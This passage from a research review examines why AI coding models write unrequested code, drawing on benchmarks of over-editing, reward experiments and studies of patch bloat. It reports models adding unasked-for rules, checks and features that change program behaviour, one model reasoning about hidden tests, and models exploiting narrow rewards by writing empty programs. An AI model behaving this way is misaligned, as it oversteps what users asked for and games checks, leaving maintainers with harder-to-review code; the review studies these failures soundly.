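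In one of the narrow cases, from the Python code checker pylint, the task is to produce diagrams that show the types written in the code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so any solution that calls it something else fails. In a case from the mathematics library sympy, the tests are too wide. They cover three faults that the developers fixed at once, but only one of them is in the description.

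OpenAI also describes a case in which unrequested code helped GPT-5.2 pass the tests. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and continued, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model had seen information about the solution in training. The case also fits the idea of coding for a test that might exist, although the model was drawing on a memory and not covering several possibilities.

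Nobody appears to have shown that such tests cause models to write extra code. OpenAI's audit did not compare patch sizes, and it examined a benchmark that measures finished models. The tests could shape a model's habits only if the tasks used in training had the same flaw. They probably do, since *Rufus-Air* takes some of its tasks from public pull requests (proposed code changes) and the tests that came with them, which is also how SWE-bench began. This source causes problems because, according to a second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, developers write these tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. The audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of that benchmark as a replacement. The faults included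 overly strict tests and hidden requirements, but also tests that checked too little.

A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the original tests and the other with tests that check only stated behaviour, and compare the size of their patches.

### Putting edit size into the reward

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, ran the closest available test of the reward itself. They took working Python functions, planted one to ten small bugs in each, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to repair them. Because they planted the bugs, they knew the smallest repair. Their main measure, the excess edit *e*, is roughly the share of the function that the model changed beyond the smallest repair.

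The reward for a repair that passes the tests is *r* = 0.1 − *e*. A repair that fails, or that Python cannot read, gets −0.2. The two are equal when 0.1 − *e* = −0.2, which gives *e* = 0.3. Above that point, a working repair scores less than a broken one:

| Repair | Excess edit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, with the smallest possible change | 0 | 0.10 |
| Passes, with a slightly larger change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
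| Passes, with a fifth of the function changed needlessly | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Passes, at the break-even point | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes, with two fifths changed needlessly | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fails | any | −0.20 |

In a function of 100 tokens where one token is wrong, a model that replaces 41 tokens to fix it lands in the row with an excess of 0.40. Such a harsh rule might be expected to make the model worse at fixing bugs, but it did not. Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with four versions of the reward and tested it on kinds of bugs that it had not met in training:

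| Reward | Repairs that pass | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and code complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Full reward (correctness and edit size) | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The full reward left about a quarter as much excess as rewarding correctness alone, and slightly more repairs passed. The score for added complexity measures how much more branching and nesting a repair has than the original solution. Oddly, including this score in the reward increased the added complexity. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the score is too coarse for such small repairs.

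This comparison supports the claim that a reward for correctness leaves extra edits in place. It doesn't show that such a reward creates them, because the table has no row for the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues report an excess of 0.089 for the untrained model in another experiment, but that experiment used different programs with one bug each, so the figure can't be compared with those in the table.

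The model reached a pass rate of 77.5% when rewarded for edit size alone, with no reward for passing tests, because the smallest repair in this dataset is correct by construction. New features are harder to grade this way because they have no known smallest patch. A trainer could compare the model's patch with a human-written one, but the model might then lose reward for adding a check that the human forgot.

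Rewards that leave out correctness can fail badly. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, one team rewarded code quality alone and got a model that wrote empty programs or only comments. Another team found that models trained on a simple security reward learned that writing no code is always secure. For the same reason, a penalty for code size needs to be combined with tests of whether the code works.

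### Copying small repairs against reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to teach a model to make small repairs. In the simplest, supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the smallest repair for each broken program. In a variant, it learned from its own attempts, using the three smallest of up to eight that passed. In preference training, it learned to favour its smallest passing repair over its largest. In reinforcement learning, it received the reward described above. They also measured general programming ability with LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems on which the model scored 32.6% before this training.

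| Training | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess edit, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the smallest repairs looked excellent on the kinds of bugs it had covered, but its pass rate fell by half on new ones. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular bugs. The method's tiny excess edit is misleading because the measure includes only repairs that pass. Reinforcement learning produced smaller repairs on new bugs than the two middle methods, with about the same pass rate, and was the only method that did not reduce general ability. It kept the smaller edits when Zhu and colleagues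 cut the attempts per program from 16 to 8, so its advantage does not come from more attempts.

The preference for small edits also carried over to another programming language. Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on single-function bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess edit fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess edit fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models fixed few of these bugs, so the excess-edit averages are based on a small number of repairs. Larger models and patches that span many files remain untested.

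### Other proposed causes

A reward that ignores size can preserve extra code, but something else must lead the model to write it. One possible cause is a preference for longer answers. Many models are trained on comparisons in which people, or other models, pick the better of two answers, and the model learns to write the kind that gets picked. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding that, for ordinary text, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from such training. It also reports that GRPO, the method in *Rufus-Air*, tends to lengthen responses, especially wrong ones. But a response includes reasoning and explanation as well as code, so a longer response need not contain a longer patch. The review found no study of code that separates length from quality in these rewards.

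Models may write extra code because they imitate production code, which needs safeguards against rare failures because many people depend on it, but this is a conjecture. Karpathy complained to Patel about the coding models he used while writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from start to finish. He said the models "keep trying to make a production code base", with error handling he did not need. They also kept suggesting a standard component for coordinating several processors, although he had written his own. He attributed this to their memory of the typical ways of doing things on the internet. His account fits the idea that models fill gaps with whatever is common in similar code, but it is one programmer's experience with the models of 2025.

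*Beyond Passing Tests* mentions a related problem with training data. One team repeatedly revised programs to make them more secure, which left them "overengineered", and models trained on these programs became less useful for coding. This is some evidence that overbuilt examples do harm, but it does not show that the models wrote more needless code.

The idea that models write needless error handling because training penalizes crashes is also a conjecture. An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless some part of the code catches it. In an October post on X, Karpathy (2025) described models as "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed reinforcement learning, though he admitted that he did not know what the laboratories were doing. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible mechanism, using the example of a function that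 should fetch a number from a database but logs a warning and returns 0 if the query fails. The function passes a test that only checks whether the program keeps running, but the rest of the program then treats 0 as the real number. The same function would fail a test that feeds in a broken query and expects an error, so the effect depends on which tests the trainers use.

Published recipes offer only indirect support. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* subtracts reward when an agent's session produces certain errors, such as an invalid command or a failed execution, but has no separate penalty for exceptions in the finished program. An agent might still learn to avoid errors in general, but nobody seems to have checked whether penalizing session errors leads to more error handling in the patch.

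Crash penalties could explain only part of the extra code. Wang and colleagues had two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label working patches that were longer than the human-written ones. The models marked 20–30% as overly defensive and about 60% as simply wordy, for instance because they stored intermediate results in unneeded variables.

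## How much unrequested code a single change contains

To measure how much extra code a model writes, researchers need to know the smallest patch that would have worked. Planted bugs provide that baseline, and Zhu and colleagues used them to test the leading models and to train small ones.

### Repairs with a known minimum

Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that come with solutions and tests. They planted one fault in 232 of the solutions and two in each of the other 168, and checked that every damaged function failed its original tests. The faults are small, such as a `<` changed to `<=`, a sort run in reverse order, or a mean replaced by a median. The functions have about 10 lines of code on average and 34 at most. Half of the repairs need only one changed token (a unit of Python code such as a name, a number or an operator), and no repair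 touches more than two lines.

Each model received a description of the problem, the damaged function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The instructions also prohibited changes to the function's inputs, default values or documentation.

To measure the size of a repair, Zhu and colleagues remove comments and count the fewest tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the buggy function into the repaired one. Dividing this count by the length of the longer function gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance, which also set the reward in the training experiments, is

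*d*(model's repair, buggy function) − *d*(reference repair, buggy function).

Suppose a buggy function has 60 tokens, one of which is wrong. The reference repair changes one token, so its distance from the buggy function is 1/60, or about 0.017. If the model returns a 150-token rewrite that takes 100 token edits to reach, its distance is 100/150, or about 0.667. The excess is 0.667 − 0.017 = 0.65. A 300-token rewrite with 250 edits would have an excess of only 0.82, so the measure rises more slowly as additions get very large.

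A short patch can still make code harder to follow, so the benchmark also reports added cognitive complexity, a measure also used in the training experiments. This is the cognitive complexity score of the model's repair minus that of the reference. An `if` statement on its own adds one point to the score, and an `if` inside a loop adds two.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair also had the lower excess edit distance 94.8% of the time and the lower added complexity 72.7% of the time. Excess edit distance is therefore a good stand-in for reviewers' judgement of how easy a repair is to review, at least for functions this short.

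### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. These are eleven of the settings with reasoning. The first three columns of figures come from the plain request, and the last comes from a request that also asked the model to preserve the original code:

| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Excess when asked to preserve code |
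|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 0.094 | 0.13 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 | 0.048 |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.100 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 0.54 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 | 0.218 |
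| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 | 0.228 |

In a function of average length (110 tokens), GPT-5.5's excess amounts to roughly 33 to 49 unneeded token edits, depending on whether the model replaces code or adds it. Claude Opus 4.6's excess is about 7. Every model in the table over-edits, some several times as much as others.

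The models that fix the most bugs also tend to make the smallest edits, but the two are only loosely related. Kimi K2.5 repaired 83.5% of the functions, about as many as GPT-5.5, with half the excess editing. OpenAI's models improved from one release to the next, while Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly more excess than Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same function to repair, five times each. The function has a wrong boundary, and changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its repair and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task does not require a long repair.

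Hard bugs do not explain the large edits either. Models repaired 87.4% of the functions in which a slice (a selected part of a list) started or ended one place off, yet these repairs had an average excess of 0.353, the largest for any kind of fault listed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may take a small boundary error as a sign of missing checks or unsafe code nearby, and so treat the whole function as unreliable.

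Reasoning has mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared in detail, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's excess was about 0.30 with or without reasoning, but its repairs were more complex with it. Larger models don't always have less excess. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which Zhu and colleagues tested from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger models fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

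### Asking the model to keep the original code

The second request added only the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over the 50 settings, this lowered the excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added complexity by 26.6%. The excess edit distance fell in every setting. It nearly halved for GPT-5.5 but changed little for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a smaller excess to begin with.

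With the clause, the models' average pass rate on bug fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.1 points. This is likely because a model that changes less working code has fewer chances to break it.

Stricter wording had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, the one model on which Zhu and colleagues compared several versions:

| Instruction | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance |
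|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

A three-line limit suits this benchmark because no reference repair needs more than two lines, but it would do harm where a bug needs a larger fix.

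Even the plain request may invite extra code, because it asks the model to "fix and complete" a function that is already complete, and a model could reasonably take this to mean that something is missing. Both versions of the request contain the phrase, so it cannot explain the effect of the added clause, but it may have led to more unrequested code in all of the results.

### What the largest repairs add

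A repair can also be large because it fixes the bug in a different but valid way. To find out how often this happens, one annotator examined 100 working repairs with a high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternatives (17.7% of the decided cases) and could not decide about 4. This is a small audit by one person, but it suggests that most repairs with a high excess do contain unnecessary edits.

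Zhu and colleagues then sorted the extra code into five patterns. They collected 10,000 repairs by five models, of which 8,195 passed the tests, and GPT-5.5 labelled the 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels:

| Pattern | Share | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Adds broad checks or fallbacks | To correct a check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing and handling for several kinds of input |
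| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solves the task again instead of repairing the code | To correct a check for empty input, DeepSeek V3.2 also replaced a simple count of fruit with its own loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changes the function's outputs or side effects | While repairing a processor monitor, GPT-5.5 made it write one JSON list instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adds features such as plots or reports | To correct two numbers in a plotting function, DeepSeek V3.2 also added a curve, a legend and a grid |
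| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adds backup resources or built-in data | While repairing a word counter, GPT-5.5 added its own list of common words as a backup |

Contract drift comes closest to an invented requirement. Nobody asked for the processor monitor to use a new file format. The change passed the tests, but it would break a program that reads the file line by line.

The label "defensive generalization" does not separate several different kinds of code. A check that rejects input the function used to accept enforces a new rule, as the 365-day limit does in the shop's program. Code that accepts additional input formats is similar to the shop program's support for "legacy" date formats. A check for something that can never happen is only needless complexity. A dependency fallback is written for an assumed failure that may or may not be realistic. A data-flow rewrite does not necessarily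 impose a rule, and feature accretion is a form of scope creep.

Five models labelled a sample of 500 repairs to test whether they would apply the categories consistently. Their labels were least reliable for contract drift, the pattern closest to an invented requirement. Agreement was 0.40 for contract drift and at least 0.66 for each of the other patterns, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

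GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, about twice an equal share among the five models. The published shares with and without its repairs imply that about 81% of its large repairs contained defensive generalization, compared with 53% for the other four models. The high figure in the table is therefore partly due to GPT-5.5.

Small repairs can also change what a function does. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 working repairs and found contract drift in 17.9% of those with an excess above 0 but no more than 0.1, so a limit on edit size would miss some unrequested changes in behaviour. Across repairs of all sizes, the rate was about 19% for contract drift and 25% for defensive generalization. These are among the few figures that approximate how often models invent rules, but they depend on one model's labels and on artificial bugs.

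### Counting unneeded lines

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,751 programs with one to four planted bugs, each confined to a single line. Its main measure is precision, the share of the lines a model changed that were needed for the repair. If a model changes 12 lines to fix two bugs when two of those lines would have been enough, its precision is 2/12, or 17%. A second measure, recall, is the share of the bugs that the model fixed.

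This method penalizes alternative repairs less than a comparison with one reference does. For each bug, a program tests whether the model's edits fix it, then searches for the fewest of those edits that still work. A repair that needs up to two more lines than the reference loses no precision.

Although the prompt asked for minimal edits, no model exceeded 72% precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 71.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.4%. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning passed the tests most often, at 79.0%, but its precision was 45.0%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% with a precision of 39.7%. These figures are lower than they would be for an ordinary sample of bugs, because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly.

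Newer models did better on a smaller set of 484 programs, which has longer bugs and includes code from real projects. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached a precision of 77.8%, while GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%, although it passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore over-edited more than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks, which measure over-editing differently.

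Both papers also find that instructions help. When Chai and colleagues removed the request for minimal edits, precision fell for every model they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell to below 20%.

Chai and colleagues let models retry their repairs up to three times, in some runs with the tests and error messages available. More programs passed, but the precision of the repairs stayed the same or fell in most cases. Claude Code, a coding agent that could run the tests, reached only about 50% precision. The models apparently used the feedback to rewrite more code instead of narrowing down the fault.

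Chai and colleagues examined a sample of working repairs that fixed every bug but changed too much. They attributed 9.8% to redundant checks and 66.8% to changes in code that was already correct. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' much higher figure of 64.2% for defensive generalization, which covers only the largest repairs, counts several patterns per repair and comes from a different mix of models.

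### Patches for real projects

Planted bugs give a clear baseline, but they are simpler than most programming work. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared models' patches for real problems from SWE-bench Verified with the human-written patches. They ran the same agent program with different models and included only patches that passed the hidden tests.

Their measure is the bloat ratio, the number of characters in the model's patch divided by the number in the reference patch. If the reference has 400 characters and the model's patch has 700, the ratio is 1.75. Before counting, they removed new files, files in languages other than Python, and changes to tests. This excludes temporary scripts, but also any needless class that a model puts in a new file.

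The models' patches were consistently longer, on average, than the human ones. For every model, more than 15% of the working patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human patch, so the higher average is not due to a few extreme cases. Models that solved more tasks did not write noticeably shorter patches. Newer models tended to have a higher average length ratio and a larger share of patches above 1.5.

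That trend may partly reflect a different mix of tasks, because each model's average covers only the tasks it solved. Dividing by the length of the reference adjusts for tasks that need more code, but not for tasks that tend to get more elaborate solutions. A comparison limited to tasks that all the models solved would be more convincing.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), an independent analysis, compared 28 repair systems on the same benchmark. In working patches, all 28 changed more lines on average than the reference patches, counting both additions and deletions. The median system changed about 122% more lines and added about 44% more branching.

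Temporary files can badly distort such counts. One system, built on the model GLM 4.6, changed over 15,000% more lines than the references. Luo and colleagues found that 320 of its 341 working patches included edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. A raw line count is therefore a poor measure of how much unneeded code ends up in the program itself.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that systems write smaller patches when asked to. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small patches changed 209% more lines than the references, compared with 191% for systems whose prompts did not mention size. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' preservation experiment, but the systems also differ in their models, tools and procedures, and a developer might add such an instruction because a system writes large patches. Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause, so their experiment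 is better evidence that an instruction can reduce over-editing. The comparison between systems suggests that other parts of an agent's design can outweigh such an instruction. For example, systems that revised their patches repeatedly changed 406% more lines than the references, compared with 96% for those that did not.

### Whether the reference is the right minimum

The bloat ratio measures needless code only if the reference patch contains everything the task needs and nothing more. Wang, Yang and colleagues assumed this when they had two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge why patches were too long. They told the judges that the reference was "assumed to be the minimal, optimal solution" and required them to name at least one cause. Besides wordy and overly defensive code, the judges found scope creep in 50–65% of the longer patches, excessive comments or documentation in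 20–30%, and overengineering in about 10%.

The judges could not answer that the extra code was justified. Under their instructions, even a useful check that the human developer forgot counts as overly defensive. The percentages describe how the longer patches differ from the human ones, and some of those differences may be improvements.

Reference solutions can lack useful fixes or contain unneeded changes. Of the repairs that Chai and colleagues inspected, 1.9% scored low on precision because the model had fixed a real bug that the reference still contained. To build training data, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to select developer patches that were minimal and free of unneeded changes, and it accepted only 4,109 of 11,821 (35%). The patches came from the training part of SWE-bench and the judge was a language model, so the figure does not apply directly to SWE-bench Verified. But if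 many human patches contain unneeded changes, the bloat ratio understates how much extra code models write.

Even for a planted bug, the reference repair may not be the smallest. In Zhu and colleagues' training experiments, 8.5% of the correct repairs for unfamiliar kinds of bugs changed fewer tokens than the reference repair did.

A more direct check is to remove code and rerun the tests. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten patches that other systems had written. Across four systems, it cut the average excess over the reference from 242% to 4%, while the number of solved tasks stayed about the same or rose. Much of the extra code was therefore unnecessary for passing the tests. The shortened patches also made the programs grow by about 40% less than the human patches did, another sign that the references are not minimal.

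In the same experiment, Luo and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, without special training, to cut unnecessary code. It too shortened the patches, but each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. Some code that looked unnecessary was part of the fix. Tests also miss many requirements, so even a cut that passes them may remove a check that somebody needed.

A single patch that is longer than the reference is therefore weak evidence of unrequested code. Averages over hundreds of tasks are more informative, because occasional omissions in the reference patches are unlikely to explain why so many different systems write longer ones.

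### Passing patches that behave differently

The size of a patch does not show whether its extra code changes what the program does. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave their two judges the problem description and both patches, and asked them to identify any difference in behaviour, such as a different result or error. The judges were told to ignore comments, formatting and most differences in message wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 found a difference in 66% of the working patches and GPT-5 mini in 62%. In 57% of the working patches, both judges found a difference.

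The share was above half for every model and higher for newer ones. About a third of the patches differed in ordinary cases, and about a third in unusual ones such as empty or missing values. About 20% left out something that the reference did, and more than 10% contained unrelated changes in behaviour.

The two judges agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a patch differed, far more often than expected by chance. But they followed the same instructions, which again treated the reference as correct, and neither ran the code, so they could have made the same mistakes.

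Running the code gives a lower figure. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) had a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times on both patches to exclude unstable results. They found such a test for 29.6% of the working patches by three older systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. This figure excludes any difference that the generated tests failed to trigger, and patches by the newer models in the 57% result may also differ more often.

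Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. In 36, the model and the human had changed the same behaviour in different ways. In 21, or 27.3%, the difference came from a change in behaviour that only the model had made. Thirteen of these handled additional situations, for example with a safety check or a special case, and the other eight changed logic that the human had left alone. Only four of the 77 differed because the model had left out a change.

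If the sample is typical, about 8% of all working patches by these systems (27.3% of 29.6%) changed behaviour that the human patch left unchanged, in a way a test could detect. This is a rough estimate of unrequested behaviour, not of invented requirements, because some additions may follow from implicit requirements.

Wang, Pradel and Liu also tried to decide which of the 77 patches were wrong. They classed 22 as incorrect. One of these, for the web framework Django, fixed the reported bug but also repeated a line, which put duplicate entries in a list. They classed four as correct, in two cases because the human patch also contained the irrelevant change. They could not classify the remaining 51 (66.2%), even with the issue description, the existing tests and both patches.

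## What the extra code does to a project over time

Once a patch is part of a program, later changes have to fit it. Suppose next year the shop owner asks for a report comparing this year's orders with last year's. The agent that builds the report reuses the date filter, but its 365-day limit gets in the way. Deleting the limit would be simplest, but its test and its sentence in the manual make it look like a requirement. A cautious agent will keep it and add a setting that turns it off for reports, and any code that uses the filter must then choose a setting. The other additions also affect later code, since a new `--until` option should accept the same three date formats as `--since`, and a customer filter should follow the abstract class.

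In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes adding support for the code-hosting service GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded. The existing code treats an access token as optional because anyone can read public projects without one. The agent, Windsurf running Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote new functions that required a token. When later code called them without one, the program failed to compile, and Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent. The agent kept the requirement and passed an empty string in place of the missing token, a workaround that every call to these functions would have needed. The proper fix was to make the token optional by adding one question mark to the function's declaration.

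Doernenburg noticed this and corrected it, so his account shows how an invented rule starts to spread but not how much it would have harmed the project. He calls the account an anecdote, and he got better code from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

### Agents extending their own programs

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested what happens when nobody steps in. Their benchmark has 36 programming problems split into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints it must add support for other languages, search by code structure and make automatic corrections. Each specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. At each later checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation and must build on its own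 code. It never sees the tests or their results.

Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of quality. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a mass of

*C* × √*L*,

where *L* is its number of lines and *C* is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it (roughly one plus the number of decisions it makes). Erosion is the mass of all functions with *C* above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

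The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. It is a closer measure of needless complexity than erosion, because splitting a large function into smaller ones lowers erosion without removing any code.

Across 15 models, erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard component to read the command's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the component with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

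Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in these projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, while erosion averaged 0.34 and 0.68. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps are not equivalent. A checkpoint adds a feature to a young program, while a step in the human projects is the gap between two randomly sampled changes, often in a large and mature codebase. Some of the 137 patterns used to measure verbosity also came from agent-written code, which biases the measure against agents.

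An "anti-slop" prompt, which told the agent to avoid wordy code, excessive defensive code and unnecessary abstractions, made a large difference to both measures:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
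| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The agents started with cleaner code, but it generally deteriorated at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. The cleaner programs were no more likely to be correct, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer checkpoints. That drop may be exaggerated, because the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run.

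Erosion at one checkpoint hardly predicts the pass rate at the next, so eroded code doesn't appear to make later work fail. The correlation is −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Erosion predicts the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, at 0.167, but the number of lines predicts it much better, at 0.502. Larger programs therefore cost more to extend, but the specification requires some of those lines.

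### A law about volume

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) report in *AI-Generated Smells* that more capable models write more bloated code, and that the volume of code predicts structural decay almost perfectly, a relationship they call the "Volume-Quality Inverse Law". The "smells" in the title are features of working code that suggest a design problem, such as an overlong function.

The claim about capable models comes from 90 competitive programming problems. A detection tool found 11 overlong functions in the solutions by Qwen3-Coder 480B, 7 in those by the 30-billion-parameter version, 5 in those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 in those by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and none in those by Llama 3.3 70B. It found one in the human solutions. The difference between 11 and 7 could easily be due to chance. The counts also include failed solutions, and Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby observe that the weaker models often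 failed with short code that barely addressed the problem. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, GPT-5.5 solved the most checkpoints and had the lowest erosion and verbosity of the 15 models.

The law comes from 20 programs: four successively larger versions of each of five applications. One model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote them all through MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, so they cannot show how bloat varies with a model's ability. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby ranked the programs by length and by number of architectural smells, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

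The smells are raw counts, which tend to rise with length even if quality stays the same. A 500-line program with 5 smells and a 2,000-line program with 20 have the same density of smells, yet a set of such programs would have a rank correlation of 1 between length and smell count. Showing that quality falls as programs grow would require a rise in smells per thousand lines. The correlations with smaller-scale smells, 0.53 and 0.59, are much weaker. The 0.94 correlation is therefore good evidence that bigger programs contain more smells, but not that programs get worse as they grow.

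### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in real projects. It compared 806 open-source projects that contained settings files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. The study took the date of a project's first Cursor settings file as the date of adoption.

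He et al. used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in a comparison group, because a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to Cursor growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose complexity grows from 1,000 to 1,600 in the adopting projects and from 1,000 to 1,200 in the comparison projects. Complexity in the adopting projects grew by a factor of 1.6, compared with an expected 1.2. Since 1.6/1.2 is about 1.33, the estimated effect of adoption is a 33% increase in complexity.

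The real projects adopted Cursor in different months. He and colleagues fitted a model to all the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without the tool, and averaged the differences between the predictions and what happened. This method works only if the adopters and the comparison projects would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

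Adoption raised code complexity by 41.6% and warnings from an automatic code checker by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months.

In a second model, of how size, quality and speed affect one another over time, growth of the codebase accounts for much of the decline in quality. With size taken into account, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated the code was for its size, though it doesn't separate needless complexity from complexity the features required.

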